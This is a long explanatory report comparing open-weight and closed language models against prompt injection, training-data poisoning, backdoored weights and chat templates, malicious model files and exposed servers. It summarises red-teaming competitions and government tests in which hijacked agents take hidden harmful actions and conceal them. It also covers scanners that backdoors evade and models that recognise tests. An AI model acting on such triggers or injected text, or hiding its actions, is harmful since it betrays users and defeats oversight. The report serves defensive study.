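Fine-tuning can also make a model more resistant to prompt injection. *IH-Challenge* (2026) reports that training GPT-5 Mini to rank instructions by source had this effect, leaving the model no room to improve on one of OpenAI's internal tests. That test used a fixed set of attacks, so an adaptive attacker might still have succeeded.

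The danger also applies to closed models. The ten-example experiment that Gomes cites worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. The joinery should run the same injection tests before and after fine-tuning any model. It could instead skip fine-tuning and keep the quotations in the document store, where the assistant can look up examples of the firm's style.

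### What defenders gain

The joinery and the researchers who might help it have the same access to the weights as the stranger. Defenders can use that access to monitor the model's internal activity while it processes an email, which a customer of a closed service normally cannot do. Ye and colleagues monitored internal activity in this way when they tested role markers. Researchers can also look for weaknesses before criminals do. Pandya and colleagues could test StruQ and SecAlign so thoroughly because they had full access to the models. Zingg and colleagues acknowledge that much of what is known about language models' vulnerabilities came from work on open-weight models that researchers then applied to closed ones.

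A downloaded model also stays the same until the firm using it changes it. The provider of a closed model can alter it without telling customers, so last month's security test may not apply to the current version. An unchanged model keeps its old weaknesses, but the firm can at least know what they are.

Retraining a model for robustness from scratch is still beyond a small firm, but others can now do the work and share it. Chen and colleagues published their retrained models alongside the originals, with the training data and code. A compressed version of the Qwen model runs on a single high-end graphics card, and none of the fixed attacks in two sets of agent tasks succeeded against it. The joinery could download this model as easily as the original.

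Finally, nobody can take away a downloaded model. In 2026, the US government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 through export controls, which Zingg and colleagues give as an example of how suddenly a user can lose a closed model. The joinery's copy of an open-weight model would have kept working. Running it locally also keeps customers' letters off a provider's servers, but it doesn't stop an injected instruction from making the model send them somewhere else.

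### The comparison with open-source software

Supporters of open models often borrow an argument from open-source software: if enough people can inspect something, they will find its flaws. Zingg and colleagues doubt that this applies to language models, even when the developer publishes the data and pipeline as well as the weights. They give four reasons:

- *Reproducibility.* Anyone can rebuild an open-source program from its code and compare the result with the published program bit by bit. Training a model twice on the same data gives different weights, and few organisations could afford to try.
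- *Patching.* Developers can repair a program quickly and cheaply, but have no equally dependable way to repair a model.
- *Who suffers.* Unlike most software flaws, a jailbreak can harm people who never used the model.
- *Interpretability.* Programmers write code for other people to read. Nobody can read a model's weights and work out what it will do.

The effect of openness on security is disputed even for ordinary software. Some research has found no significant difference between open-source and closed programs in the number or severity of vulnerabilities.

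Concerns about reproducibility and interpretability are strong objections to the idea that publishing a model makes it trustworthy. The conclusion that openness favours attackers is less well supported. Zingg and colleagues base it on patching and on who suffers the harm, and they treat jailbreaks and prompt injection together. Their main example is a case of misuse, in which an attacker keeps an old copy of the model to produce forbidden answers. The joinery would install a fix as readily as any software user, so only the patching half of the argument applies to it.

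Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. If governments restrict these models without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud services and providers under weaker rules, where oversight is harder. Countries without large data centres would also depend more on those that have them. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the processors that AI needs. Gomes would keep weights available and build safeguards into the computing hardware.

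The evidence for this displacement is suggestive at best. Gomes cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. That shows people get around workplace bans, but those employees were using public services while open-weight models were freely available. Gomes also cites the smuggling of restricted AI chips, but that concerns hardware. The argument is about misuse and national policy, so it does not address whether a stranger's email is more likely to hijack one model than another.

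The papers by Gomes and by Zingg and colleagues are more compatible than their titles suggest, because publishing a model's weights can help people attack it, but restricting weights can still push users towards something worse. If the joinery could not run its own model, an employee might paste the stranger's email into a public chatbot, where the firm would have no control over the filters or permissions.

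Zingg and colleagues offer "no simple guideline". They suggest that open weights suit users who want to host and customise a model and will add their own safeguards, while a closed model may suit users with little technical expertise. The joinery fits both descriptions, because it wants to keep its customers' letters on its own machine but has nobody to look after the model.

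## Tampered models and insecure serving software

To run its own model, the joinery has to download the weights, the files that come with them and a program to serve the model. Attackers can poison the training data, alter the weights or add harmful code to the other files. The serving program may also have security flaws.

Checksums and digital signatures can reveal some tampering with model files. A checksum, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and even a tiny change to the file changes the code. If a downloaded copy has the checksum the developer published, it is identical to the developer's file. A digital signature also confirms who issued the file, as long as nobody has stolen the signing key. Neither check shows that the file was harmless when the developer issued it.

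### Poisoned training data

Developers train models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can post. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain share of this text, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. For a large model that would be a huge amount of text, so larger models seemed safer.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter for each size, a common guideline, and also tried half and double that amount for the two smaller sizes. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set that were meant to make the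 model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The 13-billion-parameter models were as vulnerable as the smallest ones, even though they had processed more than 20 times as much clean text and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. Fine-tuning finished models produced the same pattern. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, because the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

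The backdoor made the models produce gibberish, which is less harmful than stealing data. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it without training the models further. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The gibberish experiment shows that planting a simple backdoor takes little text, but not that 250 web pages could make a finished assistant leak bank details.

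Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted in a model's original training data survives later training on clean data. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a program of the attacker's choice. When poison made up 0.1% of the original training data and the trigger was an ordinary-looking detail in the user's own request, the largest agent issued the malicious command on 92.7% of test prompts, and the two smaller ones did so on 51.9% and 13.1%. A prompt counted if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests did not reveal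 the backdoor.

Together, the two studies don't show that 250 documents can take over an agent, because 0.1% of the training data in the second study is roughly 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, with a trigger that was harder to exploit, the largest agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, and they trained only one model that way.

Other evidence on whether backdoors survive later training is mixed. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which three of four kinds of backdoor survived post-training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on human preferences switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. A developer who does not know the trigger has no easy way to tell whether later training has removed a backdoor.

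A checksum cannot detect this attack because the developer's genuine file contains the backdoor. Published training data helps only a little because, as Zingg and colleagues note, it is too large to inspect closely and the poison need not appear in it word for word. Switching to a closed model would not avoid the problem either, since its developer may have collected the same web pages.

### Altered copies under a trusted name

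A checksum is the right defence against an altered model passed off as the original. Zingg and colleagues point out that comparing the download's hash with the original's would expose the substitution, but that many users never do this.

A small firm may be unable to make the comparison. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that developers typically release full-precision weights, while volunteers produce most of the compressed versions people run. Compression changes a model's checksum even if the volunteer was honest, so the joinery would have to trust that volunteer or compress the official weights itself.

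Programs usually fetch a model from Hugging Face by the publisher's name and the model's name, which, unlike a checksum, don't verify the model's contents. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that when a publisher deleted its account, anyone could register the name again and upload a different model under the old address. If the publisher had first moved its models to a new account, Hugging Face redirected requests for the old address, so users noticed no change. The redirection stopped once someone else took the old name, and users then received the new account holder's model.

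The two researchers registered abandoned names and uploaded models containing code that connected back to their own servers. When they deployed these models through Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, the code gave them access to the environment where each model ran. On Google's platform, this was an isolated container with limited reach. Google now scans daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks their deployment. The researchers also found reusable names written into thousands of open-source projects, which Google's scans do not protect. Codekeeper passes on the usual advice to fix the exact version of a model and keep a copy in trusted storage, both of which the joinery could do in an afternoon.

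### Searching the weights for backdoors

If the developer's own file might contain a backdoor, the remaining option is to examine the weights. This is difficult because the person checking them knows neither the trigger nor its effect. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that works roughly as follows:

1. It prompts the model to reproduce fragments of its training data. Backdoored models tend to leak the examples that someone used to poison them.
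2. It picks out pieces of text that might be triggers. An exact match is often unnecessary, because part of a trigger can be enough to activate the backdoor.
3. It adds each candidate to prompts and measures the effect. A real trigger tends to dominate the model's attention whatever the rest of the prompt contains, and it makes the output much more predictable.
4. It returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

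The scanner needs the weights, so customers of a closed service cannot use it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is a strong result for the simplest kind of backdoor, but with only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%. Even a much lower rate would produce more warnings than anyone could investigate on a site with millions of models.

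Microsoft warns that less predictable backdoors are harder to find, and later tests support this. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional series, not a fixed phrase. Scanners like Microsoft's look for leaked training data in a model's unprompted output, but only one of 512 samples from this model was related to the backdoor. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a publicly released trigger scanner on 18 models whose poisoning took effect whenever the user asked for a certain kind of task. The scanner flagged none of them, though it found the triggers in two of four other models that responded to particular strings of text.

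Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tested a newer method that calculates a statistic directly from a model's weights without running the model. In two small models, it correctly identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then trained eight models to evade the method. Traces of the trigger remained in their weights, but the method no longer ranked the trigger first. Results on backdoors not designed to evade a scanner are therefore probably too optimistic.

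*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares a range of techniques on one benchmark, which includes a backdoor built to avoid detection. Some techniques could detect that a model had been poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. Searches for triggers were likely to find jailbreaks instead, because many unusual inputs make even an untampered model misbehave. Better tools may not fully solve the problem. Zingg and colleagues cite a theoretical result that an attacker can plant backdoors that are provably undetectable even with full access to the weights. If a scanner flagged a model, the joinery would have good reason to choose another, but a clean result would be only mildly reassuring.

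### Code in the model's files

Some attackers put ordinary malware in the download instead of tampering with the weights. Certain older file formats can run code as soon as a program loads the model, and many downloads include scripts. Microsoft distinguishes this malware from poisoned weights because conventional malware scanners can often detect it.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which someone published a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The publisher copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. The fake was among Hugging Face's top trending repositories until the site removed it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, it showed more than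 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, but HiddenLayer thought this number "almost certainly artificially inflated". A firm that judged the model by its popularity would therefore have relied on a figure the attacker had probably faked.

The safetensors format removes part of this risk because, as Hive Security notes, its design does not allow it to execute code. This protects only the weights file. Anyone who ran the script beside it would still have infected their computer, and a safetensors file can still contain a backdoored model.

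### Changed chat templates

A chat template is a small program that arranges the context and inserts the role markers. GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, stores the template in the same file as the weights. Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files by April 2026, according to Fogel and colleagues.

They showed that an attacker could create a backdoor by changing only the template. When a trigger phrase appeared in the user's message, the altered template added a hidden instruction to the operator's part of the context. Across the 18 models they tested, the trigger reduced average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%. Without it, the models performed as before. On the AgentDojo tasks, the hidden instruction hijacked two agents in 61% and 69% of cases and a third in 19%. The third agent's rate was lower because its long reasoning often dealt only with the user's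 task or ran out of space before it acted, not because it was more likely to treat the instruction as suspicious.

Defences against prompt injection barely helped because they examine text from users and connected sources, while this instruction arrived as if the operator had written it. In another set of tests, one defence reduced an agent's hijacking rate from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

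Fogel and colleagues also uploaded altered models to Hugging Face and removed them after the test. The site's security scans raised no warning because they search for malware and unsafe file formats, and the template contained only ordinary formatting commands. Neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, committed to a fix when the researchers reported the problem.

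Unlike weights, a template is readable text, so the joinery can extract it and compare it line by line with the template in the developer's official release, using a tool that Fogel and colleagues published. The comparison is less useful to large organisations, which often customise their templates and would have to review many harmless differences. A platform could instead scan for the typical structure of a template backdoor. The researchers believe such a scan would have caught their examples, though an attacker who expected it could disguise the code.

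### Flaws in the program that runs the model

A template can do more direct damage if the program that runs it doesn't isolate it from the rest of the computer. In April 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, warned that a function in SGLang, a widely available program for serving models, ran chat templates without this isolation. An attacker could therefore use a malicious model file to take over the server. CERT/CC recommended running templates in a sandbox, a restricted environment that prevents this, but had received no reply from SGLang's maintainers. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists only versions before 0.5.11 as affected, which suggests that the maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

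A sandbox protects the computer but doesn't stop a tampered template from altering the conversation. The template backdoors that Fogel and colleagues tested use only commands that the sandbox permits, so they would work just as well inside it.

According to the blogger NewMaxx (2026), Ollama, a popular free program for running models on one's own hardware, had a flaw that let strangers read parts of a server's memory without logging in. That memory could contain the operator's instructions, access keys and other people's conversations, which at the joinery would include customers' emails. Ollama's developers fixed the flaw in February 2026, but their release notes did not mention security, so many operators did not know the update was urgent.

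Checksums and signatures do little to protect against flaws that developers introduce by accident. A matching checksum would have confirmed that the joinery had the genuine version of Ollama, but that version contained the flaw. A signature also helps only if software verifies it. NewMaxx reports that Ollama's automatic updater for Windows had a signature check that did nothing, which helped attackers install their own code through the updater.

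### Servers open to the internet

Strangers can exploit such a flaw only if they can reach the server. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. In January 2026, SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reported that a 293-day joint search with Censys had found 175,108 open Ollama servers in 130 countries, many on home or small-business connections.

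More than 48% of these servers advertised that they could make tool calls. SentinelLABS considers this the most serious risk because a stranger might get such a server to take actions as well as produce text. However, the figure does not show how many servers had access to an inbox, a database or anything else worth attacking.

The total also overstates how many servers were open at any one time. The researchers saw 36% of them only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. Other counts vary widely. Censys' *Ollama Drama* identified 10,600 servers with high confidence, of which 1,500 answered at least one of two test questions. In May 2026, the security company Cyera estimated that about 300,000 were exposed, according to NewMaxx. The methods differ too much for these figures to show a trend, but even by the lowest count, well over a thousand people or firms were letting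 strangers use their models.

If an open server can search a firm's documents and does not require a password, an attacker who finds it can request the documents directly, without hiding instructions in an email. SentinelLABS recommends protecting such servers like any other on the internet, including with logins, monitoring and network restrictions. It would be easier for the joinery to keep Ollama's default setting.

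### When a trigger arrives in a document

An attacker can combine tampering with prompt injection by placing a backdoor's trigger in a connected source. Hu and colleagues tested this by giving agents a harmless task along with material, such as a support ticket or chat message, that contained a rare string of characters. Their largest agent issued the malicious command on 10.5% of these prompts, compared with 92.7% when the trigger was in the user's own request, but one such command would be enough for an attack to succeed.

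Sending such a trigger by email is a form of prompt injection, but the email may contain no recognisable instruction, so training a model to ignore instructions in emails might not help. Filters can miss triggers for the same reason. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tested several filters on backdoor triggers for models that handle both text and images. Two filters designed to detect prompt injection caught almost none of the triggers. A filter for garbled text caught 70% of the triggers that used lookalike characters, but at most 6% of those that used ordinary words.

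Even if the joinery discovered the trigger, deleting that exact phrase from incoming mail would not reliably stop the backdoor from activating. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words also activated the backdoors it examined, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

This combined attack takes much more effort than an ordinary malicious email. The attacker has to put a backdoor in a model, wait for the joinery to install that model and then send the trigger. Someone with a grudge against one small firm is unlikely to bother, but an attacker who has poisoned a popular model could send the same email to thousands of firms.

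Hu and colleagues think the most practical defence is to check an agent's actions before it carries them out, for instance by limiting its permissions or asking a person to approve risky commands.

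## How open-weight and closed models compare in tests of injected instructions

The joinery can verify its download and keep its server off the internet, but the stranger's email will still reach the model. If closed models follow injected instructions less often, the firm has a good reason to switch to one. The most resistant models in published comparisons are closed, but the least resistant model in the largest comparison is closed too. Many of the figures can't be compared because testers count successful attacks differently.

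### What a success rate measures

An attack success rate can be a share of attempts or a share of scenarios, and the two can differ widely. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition to hijack AI agents. Attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, but participants found at least one successful attack in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). The 0.5% figure is the better guide to whether a single attempt will succeed, while the 35% figure is closer to what a large group of determined people can achieve.

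Results also depend on whether the attackers adapt. CAISI tested an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) on AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, and the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks against that model and tested them on the rest. The best new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in three other simulated environments. A low success rate against a fixed set of attacks therefore mainly shows that a model resists those attacks.

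Some tests cover the model alone, and others cover a product with its filters switched on. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic published results for both kinds of test on a Claude model in February 2026. After 200 attempts, attacks had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

An average success rate can also hide which attacks succeeded. CAISI calculated a rate of 57% across five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The agent often ran a malicious program but carried out the mass theft much less often. For the joinery, a low rate of customer file theft would matter more than a high rate of harmless emails.

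### Repeated attempts

Suppose one model follows an injected instruction in 0.5% of attempts and another does so in 4.8%. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

where *p* is the success rate of a single attempt.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success at 0.5% | Chance of at least one success at 4.8% |
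| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 5% | 39% |
| 100 | 39% | 99% |

The second model is almost ten times as likely as the first to fail on a single attempt. Over a hundred attempts, it is about two and a half times as likely to fail at least once, because its chance of failing is by then close to 100%. An attacker would need about 14 attempts for an even chance of success against the second model and about 138 against the first.

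Real attempts are not independent, however. When CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Two independent attempts, each with a 57% chance of success, would have reached about 82%. Sending the same text again helps only when chance variation in the model's output decides the result, so if the text almost never works on a particular task, another 24 tries add little. Results for the Claude model tested in February show the same pattern. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, at least one of 25 independent attempts would almost always have succeeded, but the actual success rate after 200 attempts was still below 80%.

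The formula can also underestimate the risk, because attackers learn. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, successes against several models rose sharply after participants found an effective approach and reused it. The formula gives a reasonable first estimate for many unrelated attacks by different people, but a poor one for a stranger who sends the joinery the same email every morning. If the attacker rewrites the email after each failure, the estimate may be far too low.

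### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, ran the competition over three weeks with $40,000 in prizes, and the results appeared in March 2026. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against each model.

The organisers built 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used tools for work such as shopping, healthcare or finance. In 15 it worked on software, and in eight it operated a computer by looking at screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. Each scenario began partway through a conversation. The participant wrote one passage of outside text, such as part of an email or a product review, and the agent then took its turn.

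To succeed in most scenarios, a participant had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and show no sign of it in its reply. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and the hijacked agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read and gives the user an ordinary summary that omits it. A program checked the agent's actions, and a language model graded its reply.

Participants could read the whole conversation before writing anything, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. The stranger in the joinery example would not know what the employee had asked or which tools the assistant had, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single planted message.

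Two of the rules make the official rates understate how often the models took the harmful action. An attempt counted only if the participant submitted it for judging, and participants submitted about a quarter of their attempts. The attack also had to be concealed, which excluded many harmful actions, even though emailing a customer's bank details to a stranger does harm whether or not the assistant mentions it afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its official rate, and the more resistant models did so in 1% to 3%.

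The official rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both closed models. Two smaller Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had rates of 1.0% and 1.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 models also did well. The four open-weight models were Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.1, Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B and Meta's SecAlign 70B. None of them matched the Claude or GPT models, even though Meta had trained SecAlign specifically to resist injection. Kimi K2's rate was 4.8%, nearly ten times that of Opus 4.5 but only a little over half that of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

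Gemini did especially badly at operating a computer, where attacks succeeded 16.2% of the time. Three of the open-weight models were not tested on those scenarios because they could not process images, which makes the overall rates slightly unfair to Gemini. It would still have come last without those scenarios, with an attack success rate of 8.9% on tool use.

The choice of model made far more difference than the style of attack. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, and 24 of these had success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%. Between models, success rates differed by up to a factor of 17.

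Much of the design supports a fair comparison between models. The organisers hid the models' names, so participants could not single out a company they disliked. Most models faced 130 to 160 people. The organisers also asked for any filters that developers normally put in front of their models to be switched off, so the results mostly reflect the models themselves. But a small number of skilled people had a large influence, since the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity.

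Anthropic proposed the competition and advised on its design, and its models came first. This is a reason for some caution, because a developer that helps choose the scenarios may also have trained its models on similar ones. But Amazon also helped with the scenarios, and its Nova models were among the more vulnerable. CAISI contributed to the analysis, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that such contests can help users understand the risks of the different models they might adopt.

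### Attacks tried on other models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues ran each of 2,679 successful attacks once against every model. They added two models that had not taken part, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 without step-by-step reasoning. They used a slightly smaller set of attacks for models that could not process images. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Weights | Share of the attacks that worked |
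| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Open | 53% |
| Amazon Nova 1 Premier | Closed | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 45% |
| Kimi K2 without reasoning | Open | 35% |
| Kimi K2 with reasoning | Open | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 2.5% |

These rates are much higher than those in the competition because every attack in the set had already worked at least once. They are useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often an attack would succeed in practice.

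Attacks transferred much better from Opus 4.5 to Qwen3 VL than the reverse. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5, but they worked 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack good enough to overcome strong safety training exploits a more basic weakness that many models share. A simpler explanation may be enough. Opus 4.5 was harder to beat, so the attacks that beat it were better. Participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, so some of the 44 may have been improved over several rounds on easier targets. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment does not separate them.

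One attack template, which presented the situation to the agent as a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. A single participant submitted all the successful attacks that used it.

In this experiment, text that worked on Qwen3 VL did not work on the strongest closed model, which bears on the concern that attackers will develop text on an open-weight model and use it against closed ones. An attack found on Opus 4.5 would probably have worked on the open-weight models too, so the danger to the joinery came from attacks developed on closed models. Users can discover attacks on a closed model and try them elsewhere even though its weights are private. However, participants wrote their attacks without using any model's weights, so the results are weak evidence about attacks found with gradients, which may transfer differently.

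### The US government's tests

In September 2025, the US government published a much harsher comparison. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that injected instructions hijacked agents running R1-0528, the most secure of three DeepSeek models, about 12 times as often as they hijacked agents running the US "frontier" models in the evaluation. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials.

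The figure compares a Chinese developer's models with American ones, not open-weight models with closed ones. CAISI evaluated four US models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Opus 4 and gpt-oss, of which only gpt-oss is open-weight. NIST does not specify in its summary which of the four count as "frontier". If gpt-oss is in the average, the US side is partly open-weight. If it is not, the figure leaves out the only US model whose results could have shown whether openness or the developer made the difference.

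A ratio alone is also hard to interpret, since a rise from 0.5% to 6% and one from 8% to 96% are both twelvefold. The announcement was openly political, quoting the commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". That does not make the measurements wrong, but a firm should not base a decision on this ratio alone, especially now that DeepSeek has replaced all three models.

TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* states that CAISI ran the models from local copies of their weights instead of using the vendors' services. This can be true only of the open-weight models, because nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can download GPT-5 or Opus 4. CAISI therefore tested the closed models through services whose providers could add their own protections.

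CAISI was more open about this problem in July 2026, when it tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. The evaluators put the model in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and carried out two kinds of attack.

For the first, they collected 31 publicly available attacks and tried them with four malicious tasks, hiding the text in an email, a calendar event or a document. For each combination of task and location, they found the attack that worked best against a given model in one set of scenarios, then measured its success in another set. This reasonably approximates an attacker who tests several attacks before choosing one. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

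In the second test, an automated system searched for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more candidate attacks than the other open-weight models tested but fewer than the US closed models. CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust against hijacking than other open-weight models. This caution is appropriate because the adaptive test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place for the injected instructions, with five runs for each model.

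Developers can train a model on any public attack, so a perfect score against the 31 public attacks may no longer distinguish a very good model from a good one. The adaptive test did show a difference, and the closed models did better.

But CAISI tested the closed models, GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus, with the filters that their developers provide to the public, and tested the open-weight models, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, without any. This comparison is realistic for the joinery, which would run a downloaded model without filters unless it added them. It is less useful for judging whether the models themselves differ, because the filters may have blocked injected instructions that the closed models would have followed.

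The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), CAISI's next report on an open-weight model, examined what an attacker could do with Kimi K3. Because it assessed misuse, the results for GLM-5.2 remain the better official evidence on hijacking.

### Developers' figures for their own models

Developers of closed models now publish injection results when they release a model, usually in a document called a system card. The Decoder reports from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 that when the model acted as a browser agent, attacks failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8.

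The 0.5% for Opus 4.5 was a rate for single attempts. Over 15 independent attempts, it would come to about 7%, which is higher than either newer figure. The figures therefore don't show that Claude models became ten times worse by Opus 4.8 and then partly recovered. The tests also differed, so even this corrected comparison is rough.

A score of zero also needs some caution. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of everything a browser agent might meet, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3%. They were not a random sample, and the test ran the model in Anthropic's own software, whose protections may partly explain the score.

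For coding agents, the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) quotes a rate of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 against adaptive attacks, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The testers made 200 attempts at each scenario. If 0.41% is the share of attempts that succeeded, which seems likely for such a small number, 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of at least one success. The successes were probably concentrated in a few weak scenarios, so the chance would be lower in most scenarios and much higher in a few.

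In OpenAI's tests, attacks succeeded far more often when the instructions were hidden in material that the agent processed than when the attacker played the user. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, an automated attacker called GPT-Red succeeded in about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol. For hidden instructions, the average success rate was 3.77%. Two related models, Terra and Luna, had rates of 3.32% and 2.94%. The joinery faces indirect attacks, so these higher rates are the relevant ones.

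The difference between OpenAI's 3% and Anthropic's 2% doesn't show which company's model better resists injected instructions, because the two companies used different attacks, different scenarios and a different number of attempts. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers and found the same problem in tests of slightly older models. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 with Gray Swan's benchmark, an automated attack tool and its own browser scenarios, while OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on an internal evaluation of connected services.

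Independent results for the newest closed models are less reassuring than rates of 2% or 3%. In preliminary experiments by Damianakis and Psounis, a persistent attacker with good information could refine attacks until they beat two GPT-6 models on a high share of tasks.

OpenAI notes in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures in tests of the model's general conduct does not establish that it is reliable in other settings. It also asks readers to consider that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested. The same caution seems sensible for injection tests, since a simulated inbox containing one suspicious email may be easy to recognise as a test.

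### What could explain the gap

Publishing a model's weights does not change how the model responds to an email. If Anthropic had released the weights of Opus 4.5 before the competition, the model's score would have differed only if participants had used the weights to find better attacks. None of these tests measured that advantage, so the lead of the best closed models must come from other factors that tend to accompany closed weights.

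Filters are one possible explanation, but CAISI's tests do not separate their effect from that of other factors. They cannot be the whole explanation, because the Claude and GPT models also led in the competition, where the organisers had asked for filters to be off. Some filters may not help against injection. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. For an earlier pair, The Decoder gave Gray Swan test figures of 2.8% for Fable 5 and 2.6% for Mythos 5. If that pair was built the same way, the extra safeguards made no visible difference. A filter designed to catch injected instructions might help more.

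Reasoning is a less likely explanation. Kimi K2 did somewhat better with step-by-step reasoning (30%) than without it (35%). But the competition's organisers switched reasoning off for most models to make the comparison fairer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the three exceptions, came last, while Opus 4.5 came first without reasoning.

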